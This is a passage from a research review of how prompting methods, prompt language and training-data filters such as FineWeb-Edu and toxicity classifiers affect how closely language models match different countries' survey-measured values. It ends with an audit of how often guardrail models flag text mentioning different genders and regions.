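For four of the five models, the search improved on a plain prompt by more than most changes of wording do. The gain depended on a capable model proposing the instructions. When a Llama model with one billion parameters proposed them, the optimised prompts for Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS-20B were worse than the plain one. For Llama 3.3, none of the searches produced a prompt that beat the plain one.

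The program was tested on new countries but with the same questions. An instruction that only made answers less inclined to self-expression would bring these models closer to most countries without any knowledge of those countries. Testing the same instructions on other WVS questions would show whether they do more than that.

### Putting survey answers in the prompt

A prompt can also include some of the population's actual answers. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) preceded each question with five statements giving the target country's majority answers to other questions. A prompt about confidence in the government, for example, might first state that the speaker has complete confidence in the police and none in the press. The model has to infer the missing answer from the pattern. Statements worded similarly to the question worked best.

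When the questions were in English and the target was American survey answers, the examples improved Llama 3 8B's answers on 73% of the questions it had not already answered perfectly and worsened them on 18%. The share that improved was 70% for Mistral 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 65% for CommandR and 51% for BLOOMz. The examples also helped in other languages. In Romanian, for instance, they improved Llama 3's answers on 76% of such questions.

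The comparison prompt named no country, so these figures do not show that adding examples works better than just naming the country. They also leave out questions that the model already answered perfectly, where examples could only make the answers worse. Answers vary from run to run, so some imperfect ones would have improved by chance. The target was the majority answer, so a model could score perfectly without ever giving a minority view.

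Abels and colleagues compared survey information with a country prompt in 12 models and ten countries. They took real respondents' answers to the Inglehart-Welzel questions and turned each answer into a sentence about the person. Each model then answered 35 other WVS questions as each of these people, and the researchers averaged the results. For most combinations of model and country, this gave a smaller error than naming the country, and the error fell most for populations such as Ghana's.

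Describing the answers in sentences worked much better than listing the questions and answers as examples. The descriptions also worked better when they discouraged the model from inferring too much, such as that a person who opposes homosexuality is conservative about everything else.

Even these simulated populations disagreed less than real ones. Abels and colleagues corrected this after the model had answered, by spreading out its probabilities without changing the average answer:

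- corrected share for option k ∝ p(k)^(1/T) × exp(β × r(k))

Here p(k) is the model's probability for option k, r(k) is the option's number on the scale, and a T above 1 spreads the answers out. The program sets β so that the average stays the same. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones, but this step adds no information about the country's average opinion. The method as a whole requires individual survey answers from the target population, so it is most useful for estimating answers to questions that a survey left out.

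### Learned soft prompts

A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a short series of such lists that need not correspond to any real words. A program can adjust these numbers directly without changing the model.

Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, made soft prompts, each ten tokens long, for Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. They started with seven candidates for each country, derived from words such as "culture" and "values". The model answered Hofstede's questionnaire with each candidate, and a program measured the average distance between the model's scores and the country's published scores on the six dimensions. The program then mixed the candidates and kept any new version that reduced this distance, for up to 50 rounds.

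They tested four small models with a persona prompt and with a prompt containing two sentences about the culture, such as that family is highly valued in Saudi Arabia. The table shows their results averaged over the 16 combinations of model and country. The two columns use different scales.

| Prompt | Error on Hofstede's dimensions | Error on WVS dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 23.0 | 7.1 |
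| Two sentences about the culture | 22.4 | 5.1 |
| Soft prompt | 11.7 | 5.0 |

Soft prompts halved the error on Hofstede's dimensions, but the program had used the same questions and scores to create them, and distances from published Hofstede scores mean little anyway. On the WVS, which is the fairer test, soft prompts beat the persona prompt in 13 of 16 cases but did worse than the two-sentence prompt in nine. For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper reports identical Hofstede errors for China and India under all three prompts, although the two countries' target scores differ. This suggests a mistake in at least one set of results.

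Two ordinary sentences did about as well on the independent test as soft prompts, which took an average of 24 hours to find on a specialised processor. Soft prompts also require access to a model's internal inputs, which commercial chatbots don't normally give their users. A better score doesn't rule out caricature either. When asked who it was, a model with the Saudi soft prompt described itself as a devout Muslim from Mecca and a descendant of the Prophet Muhammad.

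## Does asking in another language bring out that culture's values?

Most Danish text comes from people in Denmark. If text carries its writers' values, a question in Danish should bring a model's answers closer to those of Danes, even when the prompt doesn't mention Denmark. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) suggests that a model could store what it learns from a culture's text in its parameters, and that a prompt in the culture's language could activate the part of the network that holds it.

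Rystrøm and colleagues chose their four languages to test this idea. Danish and Dutch each have most of their speakers in one country, so a model's answers in these languages should clearly match the values of Danes and Dutch people. If the model's values come instead from post-training, which mostly uses English, its answers in Danish and Dutch should resemble those of Americans. Portuguese is an official language in several countries, and Brazilians and the Portuguese have distinct values, so answers in Portuguese could match either group or a mixture of the two. Answers in English should also reflect a mixture of countries, probably with a large American share.

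The question matters in ordinary use because every prompt is in some language, whether or not it names a country.

### Egyptians and Americans in two languages

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared four models with people in Egypt and the United States, using 30 questions from the World Values Survey (WVS). They selected 303 respondents from each country, matched on sex, age, class, education and marital status. The models answered as each of these people, in English and Arabic. For a question with ordered options, the score is 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The researchers left out cases where the matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer. The table shows average scores out of 100.

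| Model | Egyptians, in English | Egyptians, in Arabic | Americans, in English | Americans, in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | 66.0 | 63.8 |
| AceGPT-13B | 46.2 | 49.5 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.0 | 44.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2 | 46.7 | 53.2 | 57.8 |

GPT-3.5 and AceGPT fit the hypothesis, since both matched each country better in its own language. Llama 2, trained mostly on English, matched Egyptians worse in Arabic than in English. mT0, trained on a more balanced mix of languages, matched Americans better in Arabic than in English. It also matched Egyptians slightly better in Arabic, but that result reverses if only exact matches count.

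Even the positive results are small. Asking GPT-3.5 in Arabic brought its answers 3 points closer to Egyptians', but they were still nearly 14 points closer to Americans'. The prompts also named the respondent's region, such as Cairo, so the experiment shows only the effect of using Arabic when the prompt already includes where the person lives.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried to improve the match without changing the language. Their "anthropological prompting" asks the model to reason before answering, as an anthropologist might after long fieldwork. The model must consider how insiders and outsiders see the culture, along with the person's circumstances, values and experience. With GPT-3.5 in English, this raised the score for Egyptians from 48.3 to 51.0, almost as much as switching to Arabic did. It also made the match more even across social classes and levels of education. The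 ordinary prompt told the model to give only the number of its answer, so the gain may come from reasoning in general rather than from the anthropological framing.

Other early results were mixed. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) cites a 2023 test by Cao and colleagues in which ChatGPT's answers generally matched a country better when the questions were in that country's language. But Arora and colleagues had found that older models' answers varied across 13 languages in ways that didn't match the differences between the countries' survey results. *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2024) tested the advice of five models, using personas and languages from 36 countries. In the tests that relied on language, only GPT-4o's advice correlated significantly with human scores, and only on individualism and in languages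 with plenty of training text.

### Changing the language or naming the culture

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn ran the broadest comparison of the two approaches. They gave ten models 39 items from the WVS and the 24 questions of the Values Survey Module (VSM) in 11 languages. They paired each language with one country, or with a group of countries for Arabic on the VSM. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Large and a Qwen model. They collected 332,640 responses between November 2024 and April 2025. Native speakers checked the prompts in every language.

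Some prompts, written in the country's language, asked for the perspective of "a human". Others asked for the perspective of a person from that country, such as a Turkish person, in either the country's language or English. The researchers also tried prompts with no perspective but left them out of the main analysis, because models switched between answering as a person and as an AI. For instance, GPT-4 rated leisure as either very important or not at all important, and the second answer came with the explanation that an AI doesn't need leisure.

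The researchers measured alignment with two kinds of correlation, for which 1 is a perfect match. For each WVS question and VSM dimension, they tested whether a model's answers varied across countries as people's did. For each country, they tested whether the model's pattern of answers across 23 WVS questions resembled that of the country's people.

| Prompt | Across countries, WVS | Across countries, VSM | Within the target country, WVS |
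|---|---|---|---|
| Country's language, human perspective | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Country's language and perspective | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| English, country's perspective | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Naming the culture worked better than changing the language on every measure. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in English, and was clearly worse for the VSM. The unknown constants in Hofstede's published scores don't affect these correlations.

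Language did change the answers, though. Answers to the VSM questions varied more across prompt languages than across cultures named in English prompts (0.21 against 0.15, measured as the standard deviation divided by the mean), but most of that extra variation had little to do with how the countries differ.

The importance of religion was one of the questions where asking in another language best brought out that culture's values. On a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), the models averaged 1.89 in Arabic and 3.43 in Chinese, compared with survey averages of 1.03 in Egypt and 3.25 in China. Asking in English for an Arab perspective gave 1.08, much closer to the Egyptian figure. DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern, rating religion as less important in Arabic (3.50) than in Chinese (3.00).

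Whatever the language, the models' answers most resembled those of people in four countries. Averaged over all 11 languages, the correlation was 0.75 with Germany, 0.73 with the United States, 0.71 with the Netherlands and 0.68 with Japan. Brazil came next at 0.35. Japanese people's answers to these questions correlate strongly with those of the other three populations, which makes Japan less of an outlier than it seems.

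Naming a culture rarely overcame this pull. The models' answers in Hindi correlated at 0.25 with Indians' answers and 0.70 with Americans'. When the prompt asked in English for an Indian perspective, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.72. The clearest exception was asking in English for an Arab perspective, which lowered the average correlation with the four countries to about 0.35. But those answers resembled Iranians' (0.67) and Turks' (0.62) more than Egyptians' (0.48). The models may have represented a religious society in general rather than Egypt in particular, although the lower correlation with Egyptians might also reflect the four of 23 questions missing from the Egyptian survey.

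Correlations can also hide large differences in level. Across all the prompts aimed at Turkey, the models rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 7.9 out of 10 on average, while Turkish respondents rated it at 2.1.

These were all closed questions with numbered or listed options. *Break the Checkbox* (2025) also questioned models in English and local languages, and found closer matches across cultures when models could answer more freely. But on closed questions, newer models don't seem to respond better to a change of language alone. When Wedgwood and colleagues changed only the language, just one of their four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, moved closer to the survey answers.

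### Does better command of a language help?

A model might fail to reflect Danish values because its Danish is poor. If so, models with better Danish should match Danes' values more closely. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) and three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o). The results below come from an earlier version of the study, which covered these two model families. The published version covers three.

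The prompts never named a country. Each model answered 300 prompts in each language by inventing ten survey respondents, and between 111 and 299 of its answers were usable. The researchers took a model's average score on language benchmarks as its ability in that language. They also measured self-consistency, which is how closely a model's opinions on the same topics agreed when they repeated the questions. They then fitted this equation, with a separate slope for each family and language:

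- alignment = model's baseline + 0.62 × self-consistency + slope × language ability

Among the Gemma models, greater language ability was associated with closer alignment in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, the slope relating ability to alignment was positive and significant only for English (0.11). The slopes for Portuguese (0.09) and Danish (0.01) were not distinguishable from zero. The slope for Dutch was negative (−0.19), so the OpenAI models with better Dutch matched Dutch speakers less well. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability helps up to a threshold, after which other factors matter more. But each family has only three models, which differ in much besides language ability, so the slopes can't show what caused the differences in alignment.

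A model's self-consistency predicted its cultural alignment better than its language ability did. Repeated samples of human respondents from the same country correlated at 0.66 to 0.84. The models were less consistent than this in every language, especially those other than English, so some of the apparent mismatch is noise. The highest alignment scores were only about 0.4.

The results don't follow the predictions for one-country languages. In Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones, and in Danish, three were closer to American values than to Danish ones. In Portuguese, none were closer to American values, although the language's speakers are spread across several countries. In English, all six were closer to American values than to those of English-speaking countries as a whole.

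The Dutch result seems to conflict with that of Bulté and Rigouts Terryn. When asked in Dutch, their models gave answers that correlated strongly with Dutch people's (0.84), but almost as strongly with Americans' (0.81). The two populations answer so similarly that a change of topics or method could easily change which one the models match more closely.

Zhong and colleagues found that a model's answers depend on its size as well as the language it is asked in. They gave the VSM to six models in English and Chinese, and the values the models expressed differed notably between the two languages. Small and large Llama 2 models also differed more from each other than Llama 2 did from Mixtral, a model from another developer, so a result for one size of a model may not hold for another. The smaller Llama 2 models had trouble with Chinese, and 24% of the 13-billion-parameter version's replies were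 unusable until the researchers let it reply in English. The comparison between languages measured how far apart the answers were, so it doesn't show whether asking in Chinese brought them closer to Chinese people's answers.

### Why might language bring out so little?

**Weaker ability in the language** probably explains some of the failures. AceGPT is a version of Llama 2 with further training on Arabic and English text. Asking in Arabic lowered Llama 2's match with Egyptians by 3.3 points and raised AceGPT's by the same amount. The extra text may have both improved AceGPT's Arabic and taught it about Arab values, so the comparison can't fully separate the two effects.

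Poor comprehension can't be the whole explanation. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's tests, telling the models, in the same language, to answer from a cultural perspective improved the match for all 11 countries. The models could follow the instruction in that language, and they had information about the culture that the language alone had not brought out.

Text in a language may also reflect its speakers' values less than the hypothesis assumes. Some of it may be translated from English, and state media or a small group of writers may produce much of the rest. AlKhamissi and colleagues observed that a model can also carry over what it learned in English when it answers in another language. Kharchenko and colleagues suggest that models may learn about other cultures mainly from English text, and so from an outsider's perspective. This would explain why naming a culture in English works comparatively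 well, and why it can produce stereotypes. For example, only 25% of Japanese respondents chose hard work as an important quality for children to learn, but the models chose it 51% of the time in Japanese and 73% of the time when asked in English to answer as a Japanese person.

None of these studies examined the training text, so this explanation remains untested. More training in a language also does not guarantee a closer match to the values of the countries where it is spoken. Llama 3.1's developers tuned it for Hindi and Portuguese but not for Dutch or Japanese, yet it matched the values of the Netherlands and Japan much better than those of India and Brazil.

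**Translated survey questions** can change answers for reasons unrelated to culture. The English WVS question is about "having casual sex". The German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version to sex outside marriage. In Asseri and Asseri's results with JEV, translating the questionnaire into Arabic reduced the Saudi-American difference far more than translating the rest of the prompt did, which also suggests that the translation of the questions matters. But translation can't explain the pull towards the four countries, which also appears when every prompt is in English.

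Differences in study design are a likelier explanation for the conflict between early and later studies than differences between model generations. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested one pair of languages and gave the models detailed personas, while the later studies covered more languages and used language alone. Model generation doesn't account for the conflict, because GPT-3.5 gave AlKhamissi and colleagues one of their positive results, and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested a version of it too. With language as the only cue, its correlation across countries on the WVS was 0.21. Of the newer models, GPT-4o reached 0.32, but Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 0.04.

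### Where does language help, and where does it make the match worse?

In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's results, the effect is uneven across countries. The figures below are correlations with each country's survey answers. The "gain" column shows how much higher the correlation was in the country's own language than the average for the other ten languages.

| Country and language | Language only | Gain over other languages | Language and perspective | English and perspective |
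|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 0.25 | +0.17 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Netherlands, Dutch | 0.84 | +0.15 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Egypt, Arabic | 0.26 | +0.13 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| China, Chinese | 0.38 | +0.11 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Turkey, Turkish | 0.28 | +0.11 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Iran, Persian | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| United States, English | 0.82 | +0.10 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Japan, Japanese | 0.74 | +0.08 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
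| Germany, German | 0.76 | +0.02 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Brazil, Portuguese | 0.36 | +0.01 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Russia, Russian | 0.23 | −0.10 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

Changing the prompt language alone improved the match most for India, the Netherlands and Egypt, did almost nothing for Germany and Brazil, and made it worse for Russia. Hindi brought the models closer to Indians' values than other languages did, but the match was still weak, with a correlation of only 0.25.

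Using the local language as well as naming the culture raised the match by 0.10 to 0.13 for India, Turkey and China, but lowered it by 0.07 for both Egypt and Russia. For the United States, the last two columns come from the same English prompt, so the difference of 0.01 gives a rough idea of how much these averages vary by chance. The larger differences are therefore probably real for these models, although the study includes no significance tests.

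The effect of language also depends on the subject of the question. With language as the only cue, the models' answers followed the differences between countries fairly well on casual sex (a correlation of 0.62), the importance of religion (0.55) and sex before marriage (0.54). Answers about leisure and suicide changed with the language but didn't follow those differences (0.01 and 0.08). Answers about the importance of politics (−0.14) and whether science has made the world better off (−0.24) tended to move in the wrong direction. Each correlation uses at most 11 countries, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, the correlations were highest on questions where countries differ widely, and people's answers about science and politics vary much less from country to country.

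## What do training-data filters remove, and whose writing is it?

Whether Danish training text carries Danish values depends partly on which text a developer keeps, and few developers publish what they keep. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and found eight ways of keeping harmful or unwanted text out of training data.

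| Kind of filter | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sources | Use only collections that researchers already accept | BERT: Wikipedia and a book collection |
| Seeding | Collect pages by a rule, such as links that Reddit users upvoted at least three times | OpenWebText |
| Quality classifier | Keep pages that resemble reference texts | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Remove text that a classifier scores as abusive | OLMo |
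| Word rules | Remove text that contains listed words | T5 |
| Address blocklist | Remove every page from listed websites | Falcon |
| Human involvement | People choose the websites or label examples | BLOOM |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own rules | Gemini |

In their reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, developers mention no such filter. Other developers describe theirs in a few general sentences. Researchers therefore study open datasets, or rebuild a filter from its published description and run it on text whose origin they know.

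### Pages that never reach a filter

A filter can act only on pages that a crawler has collected. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, but the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed in tests in 2025. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages from which most open training datasets are built.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked these files for the million most visited websites in September 2025. Of these sites, 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 10.6% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot. Among the thousand most visited, 25.2% blocked GPTBot.

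Whether news outlets blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's web crawler, varied with their factual reliability and political leaning. Of 3,668 outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check, 34.2% blocked it. The share was 55.4% among outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% among those rated low. By political leaning, it was 58.0% for neutral outlets, 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones. Some publishers with licensing agreements, such as *Le Monde* and the *Wall Street Journal*, admit OpenAI's crawlers but block others, so two developers may collect text from different newspapers.

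Existing datasets still contain much of this material. More than 20% of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb-Edu came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. The ratings cover politics and accuracy, so the figures don't show whether any country's values are becoming rarer in training data.

### One page through FineWeb

FineWeb, a dataset from the AI company Hugging Face, has the best-documented pipeline. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built the dataset of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from 96 Common Crawl snapshots (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024).

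A woman in Jakarta might write an English blog post about how her family shares the care of her grandmother, quote some Indonesian sayings and end with a recipe.

FineWeb's pipeline first compares each page's address with a list of adult websites. This check ignores the words on the page, so it would remove an innocent page on a listed site and keep an explicit one on an unlisted site. FineWeb has no list of banned words and no toxicity classifier.

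Next, a program extracts the text, and a language classifier scores how likely it is to be English. Pages that score below 0.65 are removed. The Indonesian sayings lower the post's score, and a bilingual version could easily fall below the cutoff.

The next filters apply rules about the form of the text. One set of rules, taken from the dataset behind DeepMind's Gopher model, removes pages that are too short, are too repetitive or have too few common English words such as "the" and "with". After these steps, 36 trillion tokens remain.

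The pipeline then looks for near-duplicates. It breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any group. If s is the similarity of their five-word sequences:

- chance of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The program matches 77% of page pairs that are 75% similar and 98.8% of pairs that are 85% similar. It keeps one page from each cluster at random. If another site had copied the Jakarta post, the program might keep the copy instead.

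FineWeb removes duplicates within each snapshot separately, which leaves 20 trillion tokens. A page that stays online for years can therefore still appear many times. Penedo and colleagues had first tried removing duplicates across all snapshots, which cut up to 90% of the oldest ones. In a 2013 snapshot, the remaining text was worse than the text removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords.

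The last group of rules removes pages with signs of computer code or placeholder text, and then applies three tests:

- at most 12% of the lines end with a punctuation mark
- at least 10% of the characters are in duplicated lines
- at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters

The filter removes any page that meets at least one of these conditions. Together, the three tests remove about 22% of the remaining tokens. They could remove the Jakarta post if the recipe is much longer than the story, because ingredients are listed on short lines without full stops. The rules favour continuous prose, though none of them refers to a culture or a value.

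### Where a judgement of worth enters

The post may now be in FineWeb. To enter FineWeb-Edu, a smaller dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens, it also needs a score of at least 3 out of 5 for educational value.

Penedo and colleagues trained a classifier to give these scores. They had a language model, Llama 3 70B, rate 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5. On 410,000 of those pages, they fitted a linear regression to predict Llama's rating from the list of numbers that an existing text-embedding model produced for each page. On the other 50,000 pages, the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly kept and wrongly rejected pages, was 82% at the threshold of 3. This score measures agreement with Llama's ratings, not with teachers' judgments.

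Under Llama's instructions, a page earns its third point if it is suitable for education and "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". The fourth and fifth points are for clear, focused text that resembles a textbook chapter. The instructions focus on primary and middle-school level, partly to keep Llama from favouring research abstracts, but they don't specify which country's curriculum to use. The Jakarta post would probably score 1 or 2, even if a reader could learn a lot from it about obligations between generations.

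The researchers also had to judge where to set the cutoff. They trained small models on text filtered at different thresholds and compared their scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. A threshold of 3 gave the best compromise. In a larger run, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu, and accuracy on the science test ARC rose from 46% to 57%. These gains are good reasons to use the filter, but none of the tests measured whose views the text contained.

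FineWeb-Edu has relatively more text on education and on history, culture and politics than FineWeb, and less on business, entertainment and travel. The filter made models better at predicting encyclopedic writing about belief and worse at predicting informal writing, especially in African American English, which they already predicted badly. On Wikipedia articles about religion and belief systems, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, fell from 12.6 for models trained on FineWeb to 11.3 for those trained on FineWeb-Edu. It rose from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English and from 99 to 192 on a comparison set of tweets labelled "white".

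Other developers have judged the same pages differently. Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *GneissWeb*, kept about 10 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. One of their classifiers, borrowed from a dataset called DCLM, prefers text that resembles instructions for AI assistants and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They trained another on 200,000 examples of good text, of which 190,000 were the work of a language model. They also used a readability formula meant for people who read English as a foreign language:

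- difficulty = (number of words + number of words with up to three letters) / number of sentences

Because scientific and medical pages tend to score as difficult, they set different limits for different subjects.

A document's style can affect whether a filter keeps it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas tested. About 7% of the classifier's decisions would reverse, according to the abstract, while the body of the paper gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for one of two similar classifiers from Nvidia. Either figure is large, since FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens.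 The rewriting may also have removed clutter, so not every reversal is necessarily a mistake.

Part of the problem is the ratings that the classifier learned from. Master's students rated 100 documents, three students per document, using the same instructions as a Llama model, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers picked documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

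### Languages other than English

FineWeb2 begins with the roughly 60% of documents that FineWeb's English test rejected. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, sorted them with a classifier that recognises 1,880 languages, and gave each language its own cutoff. If X is the set of confidence scores for pages in one language:

- cutoff = median of X − standard deviation of X, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

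A single cutoff would penalise languages that have a close relative, because the classifier is less certain about them. In tests, a cutoff of around 0.3 worked best for Swahili, while cutoffs above 0.8 worked better for Arabic and Russian.

The rules about form also vary, because word length and punctuation differ between languages. For several of these rules, the researchers set the limit based on how the language's Wikipedia scores, for example at the point that would remove the most extreme 10% of Wikipedia itself. This avoids applying English norms to Thai or Turkish, but it makes the local Wikipedia the model of normal writing. Some of these Wikipedias contained so much English that English words were counted among the common local words. The published pipeline has no classifier for educational value.

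Bilingual pages can be left out of both datasets. If the Jakarta post scores 0.6 for English, FineWeb rejects it. If the second classifier then labels it English, FineWeb2 leaves it out too, because that dataset excludes English.

For most languages, the larger problem is that there is little text to filter. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. In 1,320 of the 1,868 (about 70%), more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A Bible translation doesn't record what speakers of the language believe. If a model rates God as very important when asked in such a language, it could be reproducing that text, even if speakers would give the same answer for their own reasons.

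### Whose writing do quality filters prefer?

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3. The filter is a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random Common Crawl text, and it gives each document a probability of being "high quality". They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, then compared the scores with census data on each school's area.

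Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas scored higher. The regression covered 968 schools and adjusted each factor for the others. On average, a rise of one percentage point in a newspaper's score went with any one of these differences:

- 14 percentage points more of the county's population in urban areas
- 17 percentage points more adults with a degree
- a doubling of home values
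- a quadrupling of the number of students

Each effect is modest, and together the factors explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers. Subject mattered more. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Opinion pieces that used "I", "we" or "you" scored about 5 points lower.

The scores did not match other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources scored alike, and prize-winning poetry and plays scored below non-fiction. All the school newspapers were American, so the study shows that the filter favors some American writers over others, but can't show whether it favors some national cultures over others.

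Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, came closer to answering that question. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and sampled one other page at random from each. They extracted the website owners' interests, occupations and locations from the "about" pages. Their method identified the right country for about 91% of the websites it could place. They ran ten filters on the sampled pages: five quality classifiers or similar scores, the Gopher rules and four language classifiers.

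Several filters gave low scores to pages from Asia. The Gopher rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from Northern Europe. Filtering with CLD2, a language classifier, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Nearly 30% of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial products and equipment, a subject that scored badly everywhere. After adjusting for subject and length, all the language classifiers still gave Asia the lowest scores of any continent. Some classifiers mistook the names of people, places and products for foreign text, and some pages did contain two languages.

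A country's scores had no significant relationship with its GDP, so wealth did not explain the pattern. The filters did not favour organisations over individuals either. The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages.

Some results concern religious belief, which surveys of cultural values ask about. When the researchers kept only the 10% of pages that fastText, the type of classifier FineWeb uses, scored highest for English, 32% of pages by self-described Christians and 31% of those by Catholics remained. Under the Gopher rules, self-described atheists were among those who lost the fewest pages (16%). This is probably because religious and irreligious bloggers both write in paragraphs, while online shops list products. The audit tested each filter alone, but a real pipeline applies many in sequence.

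### What filters for harmful text remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters on five samples of a Common Crawl snapshot from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English documents. They identified the people named in the documents, looked up their gender and origin in the database Wikidata, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

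| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| fastText (toxicity) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Resembles Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
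| Resembles OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers removed few mentions, and each affected mentions of women the most. The quality classifiers removed far more mentions and affected those of men more than those of women. They were also poor at catching harmful text. The classifier based on Wikipedia, for example, kept about nine-tenths of the sentences that the other filters had flagged.

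The kind of harm a filter detects depends on who made it. Most matches for the Shutterstock list were sexual words such as "porn" and "nude". The Hatebase list is meant to catch slurs, but "married to" was among its five most frequent matches, so it can remove ordinary sentences about families. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues extended this work to four filters and three guardrails, which are models that block unsafe prompts or answers once an assistant is in use. The filters were the two word lists, the toxicity classifier from the Dolma dataset, and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama-Guard, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The researchers again used text from the August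 2024 snapshot and searched it for mentions of gender and region.

The guardrails MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa was only 0.30 to 0.34 between either one and Llama-Guard. All three agreed more with the Shutterstock list than with any other filter. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail labeled between 1.5% and 4.2% unsafe. Llama-Guard flagged these mostly for intellectual property and privacy, while Qwen3Guard flagged some for politically sensitive topics, which the filters don't cover.

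A selection of the audit's flag rates by group follows. HateBERT flagged less than 1% in every group.

| Sentences that mention | Shutterstock | Hatebase | Dolma | Llama-Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
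| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |
| Eastern Asia | 82.2% | 3.0% | 31.0% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 82.7% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 15.1% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |

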